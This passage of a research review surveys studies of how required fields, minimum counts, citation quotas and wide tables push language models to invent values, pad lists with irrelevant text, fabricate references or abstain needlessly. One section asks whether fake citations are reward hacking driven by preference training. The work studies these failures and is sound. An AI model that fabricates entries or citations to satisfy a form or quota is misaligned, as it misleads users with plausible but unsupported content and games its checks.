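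Comparing the two forms avoids these problems, since both are JSON and the same program scores them:

| Model | Change when the fields become required |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +100 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | +40 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | +8 |
| Opus 4.8 | +4 |
| Phi-4 14B | +2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and six open models | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −58 |

Only the first two increases are clearly larger than the margins of error. Most of the open models already invented something in every form that offered escape values, so their rates couldn't rise. An escape value doesn't help these models, which matters to a developer but provides little evidence about the effect of obligation.

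Small samples can't explain GPT-5.5's result. Even with only 40 outputs in each format, the 95% intervals are 0–9% with escape values and 91–100% without. A greater risk is that the result depends on these particular prompts. A program generated the posts and tickets from templates, and real users rarely ask about the mood of 870 replies without including any of them. The study covers two subjects in English, and its only author also designed the benchmark. Usman has released the scripts and more than 4,500 outputs, so others could repeat the experiment with their own forms.

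In one control, each post came with three replies that actually agreed. The prose judge found no false claims about opinion there, so it was not flagging every description of a crowd.

*PhantomFill* addresses half of the council's problem. It varies whether fields are required, without removing or reordering them. None of its fields requires a citation. The closest is the quotation field, which requires a speaker but not a title, author or link.

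### Do models use escape values at the right time?

*EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo et al., 2026) tested escape values on a larger scale, with 3,182 questions about products in livestream shopping. Models received images, video frames, text and, if they could process it, audio. They returned a JSON form that included a chosen answer, a factual value, the sources used and a field for abstaining. In 668 cases the evidence was insufficient or contradictory, so the correct response was to abstain.

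| Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it could have answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.6% | 21.4% |
| TLive-Omni-9B | 55.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 22.6% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 15.9% | 26.2% |

The gap between commercial and open models agrees with Usman's results. The right-hand column shows that models also abstain when they have enough evidence, which a test using only unanswerable inputs can't detect. The two Qwen models abstained more often with enough evidence than without it, so a blank from either is not a useful sign that evidence was missing. GPT-5.5's percentages work out to about 648 correct abstentions and 407 needless ones, so it could have answered about two in five of the questions it left blank.

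GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage because it and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and draft answers, which people then checked. Also, 426 of the 668 cases are contradictions, and noticing that two sources disagree is a different task from noticing that there is no source.

Training can change this behaviour substantially. After supervised training on about 8,000 examples, Qwen3-Omni-30B abstained in 83.2% of the cases where it should have, up from 22.6%, and its needless abstentions fell from 27.2% to 13.4%. This fits Usman's view that how honestly a model fills in forms depends on its training rather than its size. The other evidence for that view comes mainly from differences between three Claude models.

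Open models also do better when they can ask a question. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) examines function calls, in which a model fills in the values that a program needs to run. In one set of cases, where the user's request left out a needed value, seven models chose correctly between acting and holding back 70.1% to 82.2% of the time. Gemma 4 31B (81.3%) scored almost as high as GPT-5.4 (81.8%). Models may be more used to asking the user than to entering null.

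Models can also choose an escape value when they could have answered correctly. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), offering an "Unknown" option raised abstention by about 34.5 points. So more blanks in the council's table would not prove that the model had become more honest.

### Formats and reasoning accuracy

Before *PhantomFill*, research on output formats mostly asked whether they make models reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024) found that models were less accurate on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in formats such as JSON or XML, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. The tasks had correct answers, so the harm was that models missed them more often.

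*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) traced most of the loss to the format request in the prompt. Across six open models, requesting a format lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered them by about 1.6 more. Letting the model reason first and format the answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no average drop when the format was requested but not enforced.

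Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reports a very different result for Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to fill in a JSON form. The form required separate fields for the known values, the approach and each checked step, and many of Haiku's answers reached the length limit unfinished. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% either way. Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition problems, a difference of seven answers out of 133. Fan argues that a form reduces accuracy only slightly when a model has capacity to spare, but greatly when the task is already near the model's limit. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

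The number of required fields seems to affect accuracy more than the JSON format itself. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the problems in free text, 51% when it had to return JSON of any shape, and 34% when it had to fill Fan's long form.

Weaker reasoning can't explain why GPT-5.5 invented reactions, though. The form with escape values is JSON too, and GPT-5.5 filled it honestly every time.

### Fields that demand a source

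In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to list ten peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, without search. The form consisted almost entirely of source fields (author, year, title, journal, volume, number and pages), and the prompt ended with "All fields must be filled in."

Computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences. For many famous papers, the journal field therefore has no true value. Niimi ran each model with reasoning turned up and with reasoning off or at its minimum, and had students look up all 250 references from each run:

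| Result | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, openly not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Real paper with accurate details | 56.0% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 49.2% |

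(The last row includes papers from conferences, so the columns don't add up to 100%.)

Without reasoning, the models mostly ignored the requirement to cite journals and put a conference in the journal field. With reasoning, they followed the requirement more often but falsified more details. One model attributed Autoformer, a well-known conference paper, to an IEEE journal and made up a volume, issue and page numbers. A checker that looks up only titles would accept that reference.

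Required source fields produced far fewer inventions here than the required menu did in *PhantomFill*. The obvious reason is that real journal articles exist on these topics, so most slots had some correct answer. The models could also choose which papers to list.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four older models to support 144 claims with references in fixed bibliographic fields, again from memory. Sometimes they also restricted the publication years, typically to a five-year range ending in 2025, which left fewer correct answers. With this restriction, the share of references that they could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Yet fewer than 3% of the references broke the date limit, so the models kept filling in permitted dates even as fewer of their references could be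 confirmed. Not every unconfirmed reference is invented, but when the researchers checked 35 of the uncertain ones by hand, they judged 16 to be invented and four to be real.

Neither experiment allowed the source fields to stay empty, so neither measures the effect of requiring them. Niimi's form could measure it with a small change. Half of the runs would allow null for the journal, volume and pages, with the same ten papers requested and the fields in the same order. If the altered references then became conference papers with an empty journal field, the requirement to fill every field would be the cause.

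## Minimum counts and citation quotas

A required field holds one entry, and the model either has evidence for it or doesn't. When a list has a minimum count, the model may have enough evidence to fill the first few slots but not the rest, as in the council's table. Barali and Paudel designed *Padding to k* around that situation.

### Documents that hold too few items

Barali and Paudel took 558 real documents from public datasets in which people had already marked certain items, such as requests in emails, purchases on receipts, medications in case reports and direct speech in novels. Each document contains zero to six of these items. They cleaned the lists of correct answers under written rules, with an AI assistant making the first pass. To check the lists, each of them counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the lists. One person's counts matched the lists for 35 documents and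 the other's for 38.

Eight open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters received each document with a JSON schema. The researchers requested one, three or five items, and varied how the prompt stated the number and whether the software enforced it. A list over-counts if its entries, excluding repeats and placeholders such as "N/A", outnumber the true items in the document. The table covers requests for three or five items, and its middle column uses only documents that hold fewer items than requested.

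| How the request states the number *k* | Lists that over-count | True items left out |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| "Up to *k*" in the instruction | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly *k*" in the instruction | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| Maximum shown in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| Minimum shown in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Minimum shown, plus a line saying that fewer is fine | 31.0% | 24.3% |
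| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |

About a third of the lists are too long even when the request gives no number, which is ordinary extraction error. To exclude this error, Barali and Paudel looked separately at documents for which a model's list had exactly the right length without a number. Showing a minimum made 35.2% of those lists too long, while showing a maximum made only 5.0% too long. So most of the effect comes from the minimum, not from having a number in the schema.

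The minimum did no such harm where the document had enough items to meet it. There, lists did not get longer, and the models left out about as many true items as before. The padding therefore comes from slots the document cannot fill. This is close to an obligation effect, because the document and the instruction stay the same. But the minimum adds slots to a list, whereas a pure test would make one existing slot required.

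The enforced minimum itself explains part of the 90.1%. If a document has one true item and the software rejects fewer than three entries, the model can avoid over-counting only by repeating itself or writing something like "none found". The result when the minimum was shown but not enforced is more informative, because those models could have stopped early.

Including a number in the instruction, as either "up to *k*" or "exactly *k*", made lists shorter on average, but more of them had more entries than the document had items. Suppose two documents each hold two items, and a model lists two entries for one and twelve for the other. If "exactly five" makes both lists five entries long, the average length falls from seven to five, while the share of lists with too many entries rises from half to all. An experimenter who records only average length would conclude that the quota helped.

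High minimums are rare in published schemas. Of 9,542 real schemas examined, 7.7% set a minimum of at least one on a list of text entries or objects, and only 0.3% set a minimum of two or more. But even a minimum of one leads to more unsupported entries when the document contains nothing to list. On 105 such documents, 34.9% of outputs contained at least one entry when the request gave no number, 42.3% when a minimum of one was shown, and 82.4% when that minimum was enforced.

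### Filler that passes a source check

To catch invented entries, a developer can have a program search the source document for each entry and reject any it does not find. Only 0.6% of invented entries passed this check. But when models were shown a minimum count, 46.6% of all the extra entries they wrote passed, because these were real text from the document that did not belong in the list.

As a hypothetical example, the council's official pastes in a report that measures the effects of three policies. The report also mentions that residents had suggested two others, which nobody tested. The official asks for every policy whose effects the report measures, with a schema that requires at least five:

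| Entry | Appears in the report? | Effects measured in the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed cameras | yes | yes |
| Roundabouts | yes | yes |
| Lower speed limits | yes | yes |
| Reflective school bags | yes | no |
| Safety pledge for drivers | yes | no |

This list scores 5 out of 5 on the source check, but only three entries answer the request, so its precision is 60%. The other two fill the slots left over because the report contains only three answers. To find them, a checker has to compare each entry with the request as well as with the report.

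Real outputs from the experiment look much the same. Qwen3.5-9B was asked for at least three items bought on a receipt that listed one cake, and it returned the cake, "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL". Ministral 3 14B was asked for at least five medications from a case report that named three. It listed the three and added two that were not in the text, each marked "(if applicable)". The source check would catch Ministral's additions but not Qwen's.

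Matching software, not a language model, sorted the entries into these types. To test it, Barali and Paudel labelled 400 entries by hand. They agreed with the software on 98% of the entries it labelled as true items, 85% of those it labelled as real text of the wrong kind, and 69% of those it labelled as invented. According to its labels, real text of the wrong kind made up 62.9% of the extra entries under a shown minimum and 79.6% under an enforced one. The over-count figures are more reliable because they depend only on the number of true items in each document.

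Since enforcement leads to more copying and less invention, it also makes the source check less useful. About 80.6% of true entries pass the check, and so do 46.6% of extra entries under a shown minimum and 65.6% under an enforced one. If half the entries in a list are true, the share of true entries among those that pass is

$$\frac{0.806}{0.806 + 0.466} = 63\% \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{0.806}{0.806 + 0.656} = 55\%$$

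for the shown and the enforced minimum respectively. The developer has thrown away a fifth of the true entries to get from 50% to 55%. (The check rejects so many true entries partly because the documents include meeting transcripts, for which the models had to summarise each item in their own words.)

Cutting off the end of the list is not a reliable alternative. The paper prints one over-counting list for each type of document, picked by a fixed rule. In the list from a hotel review with only one true item, the first four entries are filler and the fifth is the true item. Barali and Paudel do not report where filler usually falls in the lists, but readers could work this out from the published outputs.

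### Ways to reduce padding

The simplest remedy is to leave the minimum out. Where a schema has to keep it, Barali and Paudel tried adding the sentence "If the document contains fewer than *k*, list all available ones." On average this brought over-counting slightly below the level without a number, but the models also left out more true items. The cost varied greatly between models:

| Model | Over-count, no number | Over-count, minimum shown | Over-count, with the added line | True items left out, no number → with the added line |
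|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.4% | 62.5% | 16.0% | 8.6% → 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.1% | 60.9% | 42.2% | 5.2% → 7.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.9% | 64.2% | 39.3% | 8.6% → 11.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 50.2% | 67.7% | 32.7% | 6.9% → 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.3% | 44.8% | 18.0% | 13.5% → 26.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 42.2% | 57.8% | 18.7% | 11.5% → 34.6% |

For Gemma, the line undid the damage without a drawback. With the line, Olmo went from listing too many items to missing a third of those present. Four of the larger models that the researchers ran on commercial services, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, still wrote longer lists with the line than when the request gave no number.

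When a minimum count was enforced, allowing "N/A" reduced over-counting from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models hardly used the option, much like the open models in *PhantomFill*. Ministral used it too readily. Its over-counting fell from 97.2% to 24.3%, but the share of true items it left out rose from 9.9% to 29.4%.

When a list is too short, software that checks outputs against a schema often sends it back to the model with an error message, which makes padding much worse. The researchers sent back, once, each short list that models wrote when shown a minimum. For Qwen3.5-9B, 10.0% of these lists over-counted before the retry and 69.0% after it. For Kimi K3, the share went from 14.0% to 78.3%. Many of the short lists had been correct, and the error message was an instruction to lengthen them.

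Extended reasoning did not help either. With it turned on, Qwen3.5-9B over-counted when shown a minimum in 81% to 83% of outputs, compared with 43% to 47% without it. For 88% to 89% of its padded outputs, a phrase search found that the reasoning before the list included a statement that the document held too few items. Reasoning made little difference for Gemma 4 31B.

The study tested only open-weight models. Closed ones may pad less, since GPT-5.5 rarely invented entries for such lists in *PhantomFill*. The study's entries were also single pieces of text, whereas an extra row in the council's table would need a claim, a finding, a source and a counterargument. The model might not find all four in the document and could then invent the rest, though nobody has tested this yet.

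### Does a quota lower quality or move the error?

A citation quota is like a minimum count, except that a model writing from memory has no document to copy filler from. *GhostCite* asked for an exact number of references in every request, so it can't show what happens without a quota.

In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) varied the citation requirements in their prompts. They had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents in total, then checked the references against three scholarly databases. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Prompts without constraints more often led to unsupported claims.

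That pattern could mean that the quota only replaces missing citations with invented ones. Suppose a model writes a report with 20 claims and knows good sources for 15 of them. If it may leave claims uncited, it gives 15 valid references and leaves five claims without one. If it must cite every claim, it invents references for the other five. The share of valid references falls from 100% to 75%, but five claims lack sound evidence in both versions. If the quota also lowered quality, some of the 15 good references would get worse too.

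Counting the claims without sound evidence in both versions would distinguish the two possibilities. Scoring only the references would miss uncited claims. An error that has only moved can still do more harm in its new place, because readers can see when a claim has no source but have to look up an invented source to discover that it doesn't exist.

More references can also mean more good ones. In their test of references from memory, Zhao and colleagues asked for exactly five references in a short paragraph and exactly eight in a survey of the literature. Multiplying their rates by the number of references per answer gives these averages:

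| Model | Confirmed, five requested | Not confirmed, five requested | Confirmed, eight requested | Not confirmed, eight requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 7.1 |

A researcher who looks up every reference would get twice as many usable ones from Claude with the larger request. With Qwen, the larger request would give them more references to check and fewer usable ones. These older models differ too much to support a general claim that quotas lower quality, at least for quotas of this size. The survey prompt also told the models to organise the literature into three or four approaches, so the change in the number of references may not have caused the differences.

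*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* better isolates the effect of asking for citations. It put 900 questions to twelve open-weight models, once without further instruction and once with a request for at least two academic citations. In the post-trained models, the request raised the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7%. (In the originally planned analysis, which used uncorrected labels, the share rose from 31.7% to 57.2%.) Asking for an answer of similar length without mentioning citations led to less fabrication than asking for citations, by 28.4 points with corrected labels and 12.6 with uncorrected ones, so length alone doesn't explain the rise.

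Part of the increase in fabrication comes from the larger number of citations. Answers contained an average of 0.87 citations without the request and 1.48 with it. If every citation carried the same independent risk, that difference alone would raise the fabrication rate from 34.2% to roughly 50%. The rest of the increase suggests that the added citations were worse, but it does not show that the answers had less evidence behind them, because an answer without citations counts as free of fabrication however weak its claims are. A third of the questions also had no correct citation, so the only honest response to the quota on those questions was to decline it.

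### Why padding may be rewarded

Developers train many models on human preferences, often by showing people two answers and recording which one they choose. If people prefer answers with more citations and don't check them, training could encourage padding.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 such votes from the public on answers by models with web search. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the chance that answer A beats answer B from the strengths *s* of the models that wrote them. They added a term for the difference in citations, *d*:

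$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta d)}}$$

The coefficient β for the number of citations was 0.209. If two models were otherwise equally strong, the one whose citation count was one unit higher on the study's normalised scale would therefore win about 55% of votes instead of 50%.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly equal coefficients (0.285 and 0.273), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. So a real but irrelevant source seems to please these users about as much as a supporting one. Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. A model may win votes for thorough answers that also happen to cite many pages, some of them irrelevant.

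The number of citations had less effect on researchers' votes on scientific answers than on the public votes. In *SciArena* (2025), 102 researchers took an hour of training and then compared answers based on the same retrieved papers. The number of citations had a coefficient of only 0.039. Supporting citations had a positive coefficient (0.155), and irrelevant or contradicting ones had a negative coefficient of almost the same size (−0.154). Expertise alone may not explain the difference from the public votes, because the tasks and systems also differed. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that on another platform for scientific work, the number of citations had an "almost decisive effect" on votes about literature reviews.

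Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes along with 169 from a smaller dataset, ResearchQA. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, measured as

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of citations that go to source *i*. Eight citations of one paper have a diversity of 0, and two citations each of four papers have a diversity of 2. The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning when it exceeds its rival by one more standard deviation on each feature, with the others held fixed, including the answer's length.

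| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | not tested | −10.1 points |

People therefore preferred fewer and more varied citations. This seems to contradict the public votes, and even the small positive coefficient in the original analysis of SciArena, but when diversity is held fixed, an answer with more citations is mostly one that cites the same sources more often. Padding a reference list with new sources raises both the number of citations and their diversity. If each rose by one standard deviation, the combined estimates would be a loss of 1.7 points on SciArena and a gain of 5.2 on ResearchQA. The diversity measure also counts relevant and irrelevant sources equally. These results suggest that repeating a citation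 doesn't make people prefer an answer, but they don't show whether adding an irrelevant source does.

Language models often replace people as judges, and Hou and colleagues found that the models notice different faults. Four judges without access to the sources marked answers down by 5.9 to 20.1 points when the researchers scrambled the titles or changed the years in the reference list. Swapping the links, so that each title led to the wrong paper, lowered scores by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. A judge that cannot open the sources is unlikely to notice when a correctly formatted reference points to a real but irrelevant paper.

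Training could also reward padding even if no one likes citations. Barali and Paudel point out that tests of instruction-following score whether an answer meets a stated count, for instance by checking that it mentions a keyword at least three times. A model trained to pass such tests would learn to reach the count, and the tests usually don't penalise what it adds to get there.

It is still unknown whether any of these rewards causes fabricated citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* trained a simple preference model on visible features of citations, without telling it which sources existed. The preference model favoured the output of the further-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. The paper answers its title question "possibly, but not proven", since the further-trained models may fabricate more citations just by following the instruction to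 cite. Settling the question would require training otherwise identical models with and without a reward for the number of citations, then giving both the same quota.

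## Tables: kind of column against row and column position

Every slot in a padded list is meant for the same kind of entry, while a table has different kinds in different columns. Each row of the council's table has columns for a claim, a finding, a source and a counterargument, always in that order, so each column position holds only one kind of entry.

A table also has two orders, down the rows and across the columns. If a model fills a table of *m* columns row by row, the cell in row *i* and column *j* has the position

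$$(i-1)m + j$$

The source for reflective school bags, in row 5 and column 3 of a four-column table, is slot (5 − 1) × 4 + 3 = 19. The next cell to the right is one slot later but holds a different kind of fact, while the cell below is four slots later and holds the same kind. Comparing cells down a column is therefore a better way to look for a position effect than comparing cells across a row, provided that the later rows aren't about harder subjects.

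### A reference as a small table

A list of references is a table whose columns are the bibliographic fields. Chen and colleagues, who found that accuracy dropped at the third reference in a list, also scored each field separately. The table below lists the fields in the order used in the study's JSON schema and gives the percentage correct for each in lists of fifteen references.

| Field | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Average of the nine models |
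|---|---|---|
| 1. Title | 40.2 | 30.1 |
| 2. Authors | 13.1 | 9.0 |
| 3. Venue | 38.6 | 24.4 |
| 4. Year | 40.6 | 31.2 |
| 5. DOI | 53.5 | 23.6 |

Accuracy doesn't decline from the first field to the last. Qwen2.5-32B does worst on the second field, authors, and best on the fifth, DOI. All nine models do worst on authors, but only Qwen2.5-32B gets more than 30% of DOIs right.

The author field may score low partly because it holds several facts. Chen and colleagues don't give their exact rule for matching authors, but under strict matching, one wrong name makes the whole list count as wrong. If Qwen2.5-32B gets the authors right only when it also gets the title right, it has correct authors for 33% (13.1/40.2) of the references with correct titles. For a paper with five authors, that corresponds to 80% accuracy per name if the errors are independent, because 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. A checker that gave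 credit for each name would show a much smaller dip in the second column.

The checker may also have raised the fifth column's score. It marked 53.5% of DOIs correct but only 40.2% of titles, so at least 13% of the references have a DOI marked correct and a title marked wrong. The program used the DOI to find each paper's record, so a DOI belonging to a different real paper could have passed.

Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect errors from Qwen2.5-32B's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes scored 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields. This suggests that the model represents a wrong author quite differently from a wrong DOI. In Mistral Small, probes transferred better between fields. The fields were always in the same order, so we can't tell from the probes or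 the accuracy figures how well the models would do on authors if that field came last.

### Cells, rows and whole tables

Search agents have to fill much larger tables. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 questions that each require an agent to search the web and fill in a table with set columns. One question asks for every Taylor Swift concert between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, concert name, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 entries.

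The scoring software gives zero to any answer that isn't a readable table with the right columns. It then matches the agent's rows to the correct ones by a key, the column or columns that identify a row, such as the date of a concert. Finally, it compares the cells in each matched pair. Some columns need an exact match, numbers may have a tolerance, and a language model judges things like venue names.

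Three scores measure the accuracy of the tables. Item-F1 scores each cell separately, Row-F1 gives credit for a row only if all its cells are right, and the success rate counts only perfect tables. Missing rows and wrong cells lower both F1 scores.

In 2025, no system got more than about 5% of tables completely right on average. The two newer systems in *Web2BigTable* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divide the work among several agents and do much better. The last column of this table is a calculation explained below.

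| Who filled the tables | Item-F1 | Row-F1 | Perfect tables | Row score if cell errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents (2025) | 62.2 | 38.5 | 3.6% | 6 |
| One person, with any tools (2025) | 82.4 | 69.2 | 20.0% | 31 |
| Web2BigTable (April 2026) | 80.1 | 63.5 | 38.5% | 26 |
| SearchOS (July 2026, best of three runs) | 80.3 | 56.5 | not given | 27 |

As of August 2026, the highest Item-F1 in OpenRouter's (2026) own comparison was 84.0%, for GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search engine. Scores depend heavily on the setup. Web2BigTable's developers altered the benchmark's questions to make 20 practice questions, which the system used to learn how to divide questions up. Without what it learned from them, it got only 7.0% of tables perfect. When Zhang and colleagues tested Web2BigTable themselves, its Item-F1 was 73.8 and its Row-F1 was 54.5, even when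 they took the best of three runs.

Row scores are lower than cell scores because a row has several chances to go wrong. If each of *k* cells is correct with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{whole row correct}) = p^k$$

If each of a row's six cells independently has a 90% chance of being right, the probability that the whole row is right is 0.9⁶ = 0.53. An agent with this accuracy would make a mistake in almost half of its rows, even though every column is equally accurate.

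The last column of the table applies this formula to each Item-F1 score, treating the score as the accuracy of a cell. It assumes six columns, the median for WideSearch according to *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean benchmark modelled on it. The actual row scores are about two to six times as high, so the errors must cluster. One reason is that an agent that misses a concert loses all of that row's cells at once. Another is that some questions are much harder than others. If an agent got every cell right in half of the tables and 60% right in the rest, its average would be 80%, but 52% of its rows would be correct rather than the 26% the formula gives.

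Missing cells can also hide how good the written ones are. Zhang and colleagues compared SearchOS with a single agent that used a simple loop of reasoning and searching. SearchOS had much higher recall for cells (79.7% against 70.2%) but almost the same precision (83.9% against 82.9%). It mainly filled in more of the table, and the cells it wrote were hardly more likely to be right. Precision is the more useful figure for deciding whether to trust a cell.

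### One name for two different scores

Jeong tested twenty agents on 228 tables about subjects such as elections, sports leagues and Korean airlines. GPT-5.5 had an Item-F1 of 92.8 and a Row-F1 of 53.7. Jeong's Item-F1 measures whether the agent found the right rows, judged by their keys, and ignores every other cell, so the gap between the two scores is not the difference between accuracy on single cells and on whole rows.

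Lan, Henry and colleagues (2026) give a third definition in *Table-as-Search*, where they score their own system on WideSearch. The table shows what each name covers and the results for one system in each study.

| What the score measures | Lan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | Jeong, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right rows | "Column-F1", 74.7 | "Item-F1", 92.8 |
| Filling individual cells | "Item-F1", 60.5 | "Column-F1", 74.3 |
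| Getting whole rows right | "Row-F1", 36.7 | "Row-F1", 53.7 |

The names of the first two scores are swapped, so GPT-5.5's 92.8 measures how well it listed the right airlines, while Web2BigTable's 80.1 measures how well it filled in all their details. GPT-5.5's 74.3 is a better comparison for the 80.1, though not an exact one, because Jeong scores only the non-key cells in rows that the agent found.

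The drop from 92.8 to 74.3 shows that GPT-5.5 has more trouble filling in the cells than finding the right rows. Most of the stronger agents follow the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 got the set of rows substantially wrong in at most 18% of the tables. In another 66%, the rows were essentially right but at least one cell was wrong.

### Wide tables and facts from other pages

Jeong built the tables at three levels of difficulty. Easy tables typically have three columns. Hard tables typically have seven, and each row combines two things, such as a province and an election. Row-F1 fell from 58.9% on easy tables to 48.1% on hard ones for GPT-5.5, and from 42.6% to 18.8% for GPT-5.4-mini.

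The drop in Row-F1 from easy to hard rows is not evidence that the extra columns on the right are worse, because wider rows also have more cells that can fail. Excluding the key, an easy row typically has two cells and a hard one has five. If GPT-5.4-mini's cells were equally accurate at both levels and their errors were independent, its score would fall from 42.6% to 0.426^(5/2) = 12%. The measured fall is smaller. Accuracy could still decline across the columns, since clustered errors would make wide rows score better than the formula predicts.

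Where a fact comes from seems to matter more. For 27 of the tables, a single web page contains everything, and the rest need at least one more source. A list of Korea's low-cost airlines, for instance, doesn't give the size of each fleet, so the agent has to look that up airline by airline. GPT-5.5 scored 75.1% on the single-page tables and 50.8% on the others.

Jeong warns that difficulty explains part of this gap, because all the single-page tables are easy ones. The published averages allow a fairer comparison. There are 116 easy tables with an average of 58.9%, so the 89 that need several pages must average

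$$\frac{116 \times 58.9 - 27 \times 75.1}{89} = 54.0\%$$

On easy tables, GPT-5.5 scores about 21 points lower when the table needs more than one page. When every table needs several pages, its score falls only 6 points from easy to hard tables (from 54.0% to 48.1%). If the agent has to open a new page for every row to fill a column, that column is likely to be weak wherever it is in the table.

### Free text, dates and calculated figures

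Jeong also compared types of cell, using new runs of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini:

| Type of cell | Correct |
|---|---|
| Date | 58% |
| Name | 56% |
| Number | 55% |
| Fixed choice | 51% |
| Free text | 49% |

Free text ranked last in Jeong's tables, whereas GPT-5.5 handled it better than menus in *PhantomFill*. An honest disclaimer was the right answer in *PhantomFill*, but it would be wrong in Jeong's tables because the answer exists.

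Jeong concludes that the agents' difficulty is finding the right value, not formatting it. But dates score only 9 points higher than free text, and the checker could account for that gap. A program compared each cell with the reference by fixed rules, which suit a date better than a phrase. Jeong later had a language model review the names, places and free text that the program had marked wrong. It accepted 35% of these for GPT-5.5 and 9% for K-EXAONE, one of the weakest agents. If it accepted 18% of the free-text errors in the table above, free text would rise from 49% to 58% and match dates. Some names would also be marked correct, so the order of the types is uncertain.

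*DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorts columns by the work they require. Each of its 100 tables has eight companies or similar subjects as rows and eight questions as columns. One column needs a published figure, four need calculations from several figures, two need projections or "what if" estimates, and one tests how the agent deals with conflicting or missing sources. Cells can earn partial credit. GPT-5.5, the strongest of nine models, scored 37.8% on the published figures and 32.4% to 34.2% on the other kinds of column, a surprisingly small difference between looking up a number and deriving one.

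Some cells in the *DeepWeb-Bench* tables have no answer because no authoritative source discloses the figure. An agent gets full marks there for writing "not available" and giving a reason, and zero for any precise number. Few table tests reward leaving a cell unfilled in this way. The weaker models often gave exact figures that the evidence couldn't support, and this false precision made up 38% of their errors. Only 12% to 14% of errors across the models came from failing to find a source. The test doesn't isolate the effect of being obliged to fill a cell, because every agent was free to leave those cells blank.

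### Row numbers and sources for each cell

None of these benchmarks reports accuracy by row number. Jeong comes closest by comparing tables of different lengths. Row-F1 was 35.4% for tables of 8 to 15 rows, 31.2% for 16 to 30, and 35.0% for longer ones. The longest tables scored about as well as the shortest, but many of them cover sports seasons, which are easy to list systematically. As with lists, an average over whole tables can't show whether the last rows are worse than the first.

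WideSearch, Ko-WideSearch and *DeepWeb-Bench* don't score a source for each cell either. An agent could enter the correct fleet size, cite a page about another airline and still get full marks. *DeepWeb-Bench* records sources for every cell, but only for its reference answers. SearchOS stores a link and an excerpt with each value, and accepts a value only if the excerpt appears on the page. But in their published scores, Zhang and colleagues compare only the values with the correct table.

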